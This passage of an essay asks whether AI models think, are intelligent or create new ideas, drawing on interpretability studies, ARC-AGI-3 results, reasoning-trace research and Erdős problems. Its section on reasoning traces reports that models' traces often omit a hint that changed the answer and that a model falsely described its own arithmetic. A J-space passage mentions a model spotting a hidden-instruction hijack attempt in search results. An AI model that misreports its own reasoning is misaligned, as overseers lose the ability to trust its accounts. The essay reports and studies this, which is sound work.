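Somers looked at how the models produce their answers. According to Newport's *When it Comes to AI*, he starts from a definition, taken partly from Eric Baum's *What Is Thought?* (2003), that thinking means using a compressed model of the world to predict what will happen. For example, a table of every sum of two numbers below a thousand would need about a million entries, but the rule for carrying digits fits on a postcard and gives the same answers. Developers train a language model on far more text than it could store word for word, so it does best if it learns rules that cover many cases.

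The definition is too broad. A weather program uses a compressed model of the atmosphere to predict rain, and few people would say that it thinks. Good predictions also don't guarantee a good model of the world. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions for taxi rides in New York, and it learned to give almost perfect routes. But the map they reconstructed from its answers contained streets that don't exist, and closing 1% of the real streets cut the network's accuracy to 67%. That was a small network trained for one task, so the result doesn't carry over directly to chatbots. Still, in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa said that the world models of current language models were "lacking".

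More direct evidence came in March 2025 from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku reached some of its answers. They trained a second network to re-express the model's internal activity as "features", each of which becomes active for a recognisable concept, and then worked out which features influenced which others.

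In one experiment, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The question did not mention Texas, but a feature for Texas became active and, together with features for capital cities, led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento, so it was using the intermediate step. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which means the model was partly relying on a memorised association.

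In another experiment, the researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line to rhyme with it. A feature for "rabbit" was already active before the model had written the first word of the new line, which ended in "a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme when it got to the end. When they suppressed that feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green".

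Their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what happened. But the verse result counts against Newport's claim that a deployed language model "doesn't plot or plan or learn", because it shows the model planning at least as far as the end of a line. He is right that the model's parameters stay fixed, so it doesn't learn in that sense.

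### A shared workspace

Anthropic researchers later asked whether such concepts belong to a common system, an idea they took from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, many specialised parts of the brain work separately and without our awareness. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that the other parts can read.

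Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude. A language model processes text in layers, and between layers it holds its results so far as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers calculated how a small change in h would affect what the model was likely to say, either at once or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand prompts, because in a single prompt a state may lead to a word only by an accident of context. In outline:

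J = average of (resulting change in the final layer) ÷ (small change in h)

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Each layer has its own J, a table of numbers that converts a state in that layer into its typical effect on the final layer. "Norm" rescales the result, W turns it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. This gives a ranked list of the words that h generally makes the model more likely to say. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. J-space is their name for the internal states that can be built from a small number of these words.

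When asked to "Count to five and introspect deeply", Claude Sonnet 4.5 just counted to five. But the lens also picked up "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other tests, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug in code it was reading and had recognised suspicious search results as an attempt to hijack it with hidden instructions.

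The researchers then tested whether the model used these states. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This is good evidence for a workspace. The researchers had searched only for states that the model could put into words, so finding that the same states also supported reasoning was a discovery.

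The researchers tested the idea further by training a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space during those conversations, and removing them undid most of the improvement. The states a model uses to report on itself seem to also affect what it does when nobody asks for a report.

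Gurnee and colleagues describe several differences between the model and the brain. Signals in the brain travel in loops, but in the model they pass through the layers once for each token. The model has no obviously separate processors for different kinds of input, and its concepts may not compete for entry to the workspace as sharply as the theory describes in people. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and its results in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

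Because Anthropic was studying its own product, outside checks matter. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) after several rounds of discussion with Anthropic, and their questions led to some changes in the report. They helped develop the workspace theory, so they know what to look for, but they also have an interest in finding it. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an openly available model and concluded that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

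In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, the writer Andy Masley (2026) argues that current models can think without being conscious in the usual sense. He borrows the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to be someone, and access consciousness, which is information being available to many parts of a mind at once. Masley argues that most human thinking needs neither, that the rest needs only access consciousness, and that current models can reproduce access consciousness. The J-space experiments are fairly good evidence for the last claim.

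Cappelen and Dever can't use any of this evidence, because they deny that looking inside a model can reveal its mental states. They point out that we learn what other people think without probing their neurons. We usually do, but doctors examine the brain when behaviour isn't enough. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a woman who seemed to be in a vegetative state and asked her to imagine playing tennis. Her brain responded as a healthy volunteer's would, which persuaded many people that she could understand and follow the request. A language model's behaviour may mislead us in the opposite way, by suggesting more thought than there is.

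### Requirements that some people fail

Another argument that the models think is that every reason for denying it fails. Sceptics often say that a language model is just autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever answer that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) likewise argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that calling models "just next-token predictors" doesn't count against them without further justification.

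A more careful sceptic might say that next-token prediction explains everything a model does, so there is no need to attribute thoughts to it. Cappelen and Dever call this circular. If "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that the model understands, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed that the model doesn't understand. But the argument isn't circular if "everything" means only the words the model produces, which nobody disputes. The Dallas experiment provides a better answer to the sceptic. If we know that the model was using the idea of Texas, we can explain why a particular change inside it should produce "Sacramento", but we can't if we know only that it predicts tokens.

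Other sceptics point to the mistakes AI systems make. Cappelen and Dever reply that small children make things up and walk away from conversations, and nobody concludes that children have no minds. They also imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans can't have minds because we don't remember everything that happened 742 days ago. Masley similarly says that he can't think as Einstein did but can still think.

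Cappelen and Dever call the remaining objections a "Game of Lacks". The sceptic names something that ChatGPT supposedly lacks, such as a concept of truth, and says that without it the model can't really assert anything. Cappelen and Dever often reverse the argument. They say that ChatGPT plainly asserts things, so if asserting requires a concept of truth, it must have one. Which way to argue depends on which claim has better support. Suppose a murderer must have owned a gun. If Smith has signed a confession, we should conclude that he owned a gun. If the only evidence against him is a debt, and a careful search finds no gun, we should start to doubt that he did it. So this reply won't persuade anyone who already thought the evidence from behaviour was weak.

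Their second answer is that training gives a model the aim of telling the truth. The heart has the job of pumping blood because natural selection kept hearts that pumped it. Similarly, training keeps the parameter settings that predict text well, and most of the people who wrote the text were trying to say something true. But a network that predicts text well also has to repeat popular mistakes, so pre-training favours what people would write over what is true. The argument works better for reasoning models, which developers reward for correct answers.

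Many proposed requirements for thinking would exclude some people. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting new memories of events or facts, but he could still hold a conversation and do crosswords. So thinking can't require a mind to keep what it learns from each conversation. People with complete paralysis think without moving, and most people never make a scientific discovery.

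Cases like these show that none of these abilities alone is necessary for thinking. But Molaison had lost one ability and kept most of the others, including a body, needs of his own and memories of his childhood. Language models lack several of these things at once, and no person ever has. Thinking might survive the loss of any one of them but not the loss of several together.

Chen and colleagues also complain about sceptical hypotheses that "retreat before each new success". This is a fair criticism of anyone who asked for a model to pass an exam and then demanded something harder once one did. It doesn't apply to Arendt, whose distinction between thinking and intelligence is far older than language models.

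### Whether they have changed the subject

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus accuses Chen and colleagues of changing the historical meaning of AGI. In Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Edward Feser objects that one must first say what it would mean for an AI to be intelligent. Arendt or Deutsch could make the same objection about thinking, since someone who can find a rhyme and name the capital of Texas may still not think in their sense.

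Defenders of machine thinking can reply that the demanding sense was never the ordinary one. A student working out a sum in her head is thinking, and so is a traveller deciding which train to catch, although the teacher chose the sum and the timetable limits the options. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell also says, in WBUR's *Brainwaves*, that "thinking" is not really a scientific term and that people have often changed their idea of it in response to AI. Many once took it to be a series of conscious logical steps. Masley believes that if someone took a current model back to 1960, serious people would say at once that it could think. He adds that "computer" used to be a job title, and nobody now objects to saying that a laptop computes.

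The reply is right about goals, since much of what we ordinarily call thinking serves a goal somebody else set. It is less convincing about consciousness. Many people may assume that whatever thinks is conscious, because every thinker they knew of was. Masley holds that this view of the mind is mistaken, and he may be right, but then he too is revising the ordinary idea of thinking.

Behaviour most directly supports the claim that models are intelligent in the narrow sense, because a correct answer shows that a model can reach a goal, whatever is going on inside it. The Dallas and verse experiments support the claim that models do something closer to everyday thinking. If a person silently worked out that Dallas was in Texas, or chose a rhyme before starting a line, we would readily say that she had thought about it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the Nature comment, suggests that the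 answer to the comment's question may be yes in one sense and no in another, and the same goes for the question of whether AI systems think.

None of the arguments establishes open-ended thinking. The researchers asked for the couplet and the capital, and told Claude to count. Claude did notice a bug in the code, which is a little like the doctor's doubt about waiting times. But a bug is a failure by a standard programmers already accept, whereas the doctor was questioning the standard itself.

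Cappelen and Dever say that ChatGPT can "wonder about things", which sounds like open-ended thinking. But none of the steps they list leads to wondering, because they all start from a question or request that someone has given the model. They describe their argument as a scheme for adding further mental states, so they could add a step from reasoning to wondering. That step would be doubtful even for people if Arendt was right that highly intelligent people can fail to think.

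The everyday sense of thinking is still enough to rule out some common conclusions. Masley worries that people who hear that AI can't "really think" infer that it can't plan and therefore can't be very dangerous. That inference fails even if Arendt and Deutsch are right about thinking, because a model can plan towards a goal it didn't choose.

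## Whether current systems are intelligent in the narrow sense

A model can plan towards a goal and still be slow to learn anything new. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns, so to apply his definition researchers have to give a model a task unlike anything in its training and see how quickly it learns it.

### Games without instructions

Chollet published a first set of such tasks alongside his definition in 2019. In that set, now known as ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take about thirty seconds over each puzzle. Language models did badly for years, however much text developers trained them on, until reasoning models arrived in late 2024. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude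 Opus 5* (2026). (ARC Prize is the foundation that runs the tests, and Chollet is one of its founders.)

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of short video games. In the format described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers leave out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so the player needs only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and bouncing.

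In the game ls20, for example, the player sees some coloured blocks, a bar and a small symbol in a corner of the screen. After a few key presses, the player can tell that four keys move one block around a maze and that the bar shrinks with every move. Moving the block onto a certain square changes the symbol, which is easy to miss because the symbol is on the other side of the screen. The level ends when the player reaches a door with the right symbol showing. A person needs about ten moves to finish the first level, whereas pressing keys at random would win it about once in 355 tries.

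ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the number of moves:

level score = (moves a good human player needed ÷ moves the AI system needed)², up to a cap

If the human needed 10 moves and the system needed 100, the system scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. Thinking between moves does not lower the score, so the formula penalises trial and error but not long calculation.

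When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best system scored 0.50% on games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished. (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave 0.37%, from an earlier version of the paper that used a more demanding human baseline.) Over the following months, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

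How good a score of 62.7% is depends on how well humans do. Alberto's claim that humans reliably score above 90% looks much too high. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's own game logs that the average human tester scored 48%, even on the easier, public games. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI has an interest in a low human average, but its estimate is more plausible than Alberto's because the scoring formula compares everyone with a better-than-average player and squares the shortfall.

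### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same unpublished games. The two results come from different harnesses, the software that shows a model each screen of the game and passes its moves back.

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and replaces the record of the game with a summary when the record gets too long.

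OpenAI had noticed the effect of memory in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness started deleting the oldest moves as well. Henry Molaison, who could not form lasting new memories, would have had to play a long game in much the same way. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

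ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much the model works things out before it acts. The table lists each score and the cost of the run, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
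| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with its memory intact and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort and only its notes. TNW also warns against the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only Sol had to use the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large gain in a few months.

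The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. This seems right. Tests of how fast people learn don't wipe their memory between moves, so the higher score is better evidence of what Astra can learn as customers use it. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies.

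When a harness is built for particular games, its designers may have done part of the thinking. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that models can see the games well enough but lack a strategy.

Banwait (2026) disagrees in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of ls20 in several forms. When the screen arrived as a table of 4,096 numbers, the model used 200 to 300 moves and never finished. Given a picture of the same screen, it finished in 12 to 24 moves, and when it also had a description of the layout and could write code, it needed only 6. He ran a single trial, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but a gap that large is unlikely to be luck. It suggests that some of the low scores in early 2026 reflected the difficulty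 of seeing a maze in a list of numbers, which people would also find hard.

Banwait also built a system around a smaller, openly available model. It scored 16.53 on hidden games in the official competition, against 1.21 for the first prize-winner. Entrants get one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet connection. His November paper also lists scores of about 100% for several commercial models, but their developers reported those scores themselves, using the public games. ARC Prize ignores such scores because anyone can get 100% on the public games by replaying a human's moves.

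### Prior training and cost

ARC Prize found that Astra, with its memory intact, used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. But move counts measure only what a player learned during the game, and Chollet's definition of intelligence also accounts for earlier knowledge and practice.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much they have trained their models on puzzles like these, but there is good evidence that the older puzzles were in the training data. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on grids of digits, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC-AGI uses, even though the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the test. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because its unpublished games were designed to differ from the public ones, but a developer can still generate many games in the same general style.

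Claude Opus 5 may have benefited from training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic developed the model after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. It also describes the model's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it can't have learned them by playing that puzzle. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

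Human players also bring a lot of knowledge, often including years of playing video games. Human reasoning depends partly on knowledge of the subject, so the ARC Prize Foundation overstates the difference when it claims that only AI reasoning does. Most people fail a well-known logic puzzle about cards with letters and numbers on them but solve the same puzzle when it is about catching underage drinkers. Chollet's formula would lower people's scores for this knowledge too, but nobody knows how to measure it.

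ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost next to every score on the grounds that intelligence includes using few resources, although cost does not appear in the outline of Chollet's formula. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. Astra needed fewer moves than most people but cost roughly twenty times as much. This disadvantage will probably fade before its others, since prices tend to fall and letting the model keep its memory both lowered its cost and improved its performance.

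Current systems meet part of the narrow definition. The best of them learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from about as little experience as people need. We don't yet know whether they learn efficiently once we count their training, and the results on Witness suggest that practice accounted for part of at least one system's score.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Scores also don't show whether a model reached its answers by reasoning. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which became the best-known argument that reasoning models don't really reason. They used puzzles they could make gradually harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves,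 which is 31 for 5 discs and 1,023 for 10.

The Apple researchers ran each puzzle 25 times at each size, on models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and compared versions with and without reasoning traces. On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better. On harder ones the reasoning versions did better, and beyond a certain size both kinds failed completely. Near that point the reasoning models began to write shorter traces, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc tower almost every time, but it failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

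Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. He argued that the models ran out of room to write all the moves, and that some of their outputs included a note that the list was being cut short. Models did well when he asked them for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. He also pointed out that Apple had marked models wrong on river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three.

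Shah (2025), in *Can artificial intelligence really think*, summarises the outcome as models deciding, as some people would, that a long, error-prone solution wasn't worth trying, which is too generous to the models. A list of 1,023 moves takes perhaps 10,000 tokens, well within the models' limit of 64,000, so lack of room can't explain the failures with ten discs. The impossible version of the river crossing also doesn't explain why Claude failed the 11-move version, which has a solution. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes. But he was right that writing out thousands of moves without a mistake tests stamina as well as reasoning. Most people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves.

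Later work supports him on that point. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs without an error, which takes over a million moves. They split the task into single moves, gave the model the method and had several copies vote on each move. Because the researchers supplied the plan, the result is little evidence of the model's own reasoning, but it shows that long solutions fail largely because small errors accumulate.

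There is less evidence about how the newest models do on their own. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck calls the Apple results wrong and blames a quirk of training that he says no longer affects models since GPT-5.5, but he gives no data. Astra's games are more informative. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added a program to predict where the guards would walk, and used a third program to check the predictions against what happened. A model that can do this could easily write a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi.

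### Mitchell's case for testing machines like animals

The argument over Apple's puzzles was about whether a model failed for some reason other than poor reasoning, but models can also succeed without reasoning well. Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models did well on visual puzzles partly by using "surface-level shortcuts". For example, a model might use a rule about the numbers that stand for the colours, which happens to fit the examples but has nothing to do with the shapes the puzzle is about.

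In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell argues that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence" and that we lack good ways to measure it. She proposes borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they can't assume those minds are like ours either. We may learn much less from a machine's exam results than from a person's, because the exam's designers assumed a person would solve the problems in one of the usual ways.

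One of her warnings is the case of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin who answered sums in the early 1900s by tapping his hoof. A committee of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions when they did not know the answers, and Hans began to fail. Hans had been watching for the tiny movements people made when he reached the right number. Asking him more questions of the usual kind would never have revealed this.

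Studies of babies need the same care. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed babies a wooden shape struggling up a hill while one character helped it and another pushed it down. The babies preferred to reach for the helper, which seemed to show an early moral sense. Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced at the top whenever it got help. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, babies preferred the character that had pushed it down.

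Someone could test Astra in the same way. One version of ls20 might look identical but have a different rule, so that stepping on the special square shortens the bar and leaves the symbol unchanged. Another might keep the rule but change everything the player sees. A model that had learned how the game works should notice the new rule within a few moves, and its performance should hardly drop when only the appearance changes. ARC-AGI-3 already does a little of this, because later levels combine earlier rules in new ways, so a shortcut that worked on the first level often fails by the fifth.

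### What a reasoning trace is evidence of

Reasoning traces are often an unreliable guide to how a model reached its answer. Weiyan Shi and colleagues at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found in 2025 that between 30% and 60% of the steps in such traces had little causal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers could remove half of the steps with hardly any loss of accuracy.

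This is less damning than it sounds, because some of the steps without effect are probably real checks. A nurse who checks a dose twice usually finds that it was right the first time, so the second check doesn't change what the patient receives, but she has still checked it. Other steps may just repeat what came before.

Work from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University is harder to explain away. When his team replaced the correct traces for a formal reasoning task with wrong or irrelevant ones, the model performed no worse. A model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid one and still got the right answer. Kambhampati suspects that a trace works like mumbling to jog one's memory. In his view, the words bring the model closer to a pattern from its training, and it then retrieves something like an answer. He places the process between pattern matching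 and reasoning, closer to pattern matching.

Evidence that a trace misreports how a model reached its answer is not evidence that no reasoning took place, though people often confuse the two conclusions. In 2024 researchers at New York University showed that, with the help of a row of dots, small models could solve certain problems that they could not solve by answering immediately. The dots did not show how the model found the answer, but each one gave the network another round of calculation, which it used to work something out. Anthropic researchers traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it added 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the sum and separately working out the last digit. The model had worked out the sum, but when asked how, it falsely described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

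To test whether a trace misreports, researchers can change something that affects the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer, and picked out the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported using the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. On this kind of question, those models' traces usually leave out a hint that changed the answer. This isn't surprising, because training usually rewards the answer and not the honesty of the steps. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta Magazine he doubted that such training would make traces faithful.

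Showing that no reasoning took place is much harder, because researchers have to rule it out inside the network as well as in the text. They could start by training a model on data they know completely, leaving out every problem that needs a particular combination of steps. If the model only retrieves, it should fail on those problems. If the model solves them, researchers could look inside the network for the result of an intermediate step and replace it with another value. A model that reasons should give the answer that follows from the new value, as Claude did when researchers replaced Texas with California. A model that retrieved the whole answer at once should give the same answer as before, or nonsense.

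Outsiders can run these experiments on small or openly available models, but not on the most capable ones, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep their models' raw traces private. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that anyone could look at the reasoning behind OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. But OpenAI had released only a summary, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model.

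## Whether current systems produce new ideas

Few people outside OpenAI can read its model's reasoning on the unit distance problem, but anyone can read the proof and look for a new idea in it. What counts as one is unclear, because people use "new idea" for both a rhyme nobody has used before and Einstein's account of time.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three ways of being creative in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combining means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. A clinic might borrow the buzzers some restaurants hand out, so that patients can go for a walk while they wait. Exploring means working within a set of rules and finding something others had missed, as the rota program did when it cut the average wait to thirty minutes. Transforming means changing one of the rules, so that people can have thoughts that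 made no sense before. Boden's example is August Kekulé, who proposed in 1865 that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, when chemists were used to thinking of carbon atoms in open chains.

Whether an idea is transformative depends on whose rules it changes. The nurse who suggested home readings broke a rule of the rota program, which treated every appointment as fixed. Treating appointments as fixed was probably only a habit for the hospital.

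Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. In *Human Creativity and AI*, Xie (2025) connects this distinction with the dispute over whether Newton or Leibniz invented calculus. Both men could have been creative in the personal sense, whoever came first. The personal sense is hard to apply to a language model because we would need to know what was in its training data. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing those problems, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he hadn't known about. The literature search was useful, but it did not produce new solutions.

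### Novelty that an observer can learn from

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition that doesn't require anyone to look inside the system. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another and keeps trying to predict what comes later. Write ℓ(t, T) for how wrong the observer is about item number T after seeing the first t items, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

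Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

If the observer stops learning now, there will always be a later item that is harder for her to predict, but if she keeps watching, each item she sees makes the later ones easier to predict.

Suppose a toymaker releases one clockwork toy a month, and each toy contains every mechanism from the earlier toys plus one more. If an observer has seen the first t toys, a later toy T contains T − t mechanisms that are new to her. Let that number be her error.

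| Toys she has seen | Unfamiliar mechanisms in toy 10 | Unfamiliar mechanisms in toy 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 17 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 |

The numbers grow along each row, which is novelty, and shrink down each column, which is learnability.

A television showing random black and white dots fails the test even though its pattern keeps changing. The best forecast for any dot is always fifty-fifty, so dot 20 is no harder to predict than dot 10, and the numbers along a row would all be the same. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that somebody keeps switching at random between unrelated channels. Each switch may bring a surprise, but having seen the earlier channels doesn't help predict the next one, so the numbers in a column don't shrink.

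Under this definition, the novelty can come from anywhere. My toymaker might be copying mechanisms from an old catalogue without the observer knowing. Hughes and colleagues accept something close to this when they allow that a well-ordered reading list of Wikipedia articles could be open-ended for a human reader, at least until she starts to forget the earlier ones. They also count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, as open-ended because during training it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. In Boden's terms, AlphaGo explored the game without changing its rules.

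"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" argued in 2024 that language models were not open-ended, because a model trained on a fixed collection of text must eventually stop surprising anyone who could model that collection. No human could do that, so this limitation is fairly theoretical. The paper also suggested that a model could overcome it by recombining ideas in its working text and checking the results against an outside measure of validity, which mathematicians already had.

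### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a small, trusted program can check at every step. If a proof passes, nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. Somebody still has to confirm that the Lean version states the same problem as the original, and to judge whether the answer matters.

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used Lean to address the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures. Bloom, who had criticised earlier attempts to measure AI by the problems on his website, went through 652 that were still open in August 2026. He picked 68 conjectures that he judged would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. Each of five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human help.

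GPT-6 Astra settled two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five, at a cost of over $220,000.

One of the five was a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest member can be, and conjectured that for n numbers it can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough. It also did so in the official run, but that cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it there.

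Astra's answer contradicted Erdős. In another of the problems, about colouring infinite networks, Astra proved the opposite of what Erdős and two colleagues had suspected. These results make it hard to maintain Byung-Chul Han's claim that machines can't break with what everybody already believes.

It is less clear whether the proofs contain new ideas. The argument about sums uses linear algebra to build tables of numbers with special properties, and Bloom found it more natural after rewriting it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. Linear algebra and the study of lattices are both very old. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to existing methods may be enough to solve even a famous problem, and that experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one.

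### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The model solved many of Bloom's 68 conjectures. By 29 October, people and AI systems had between them settled 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

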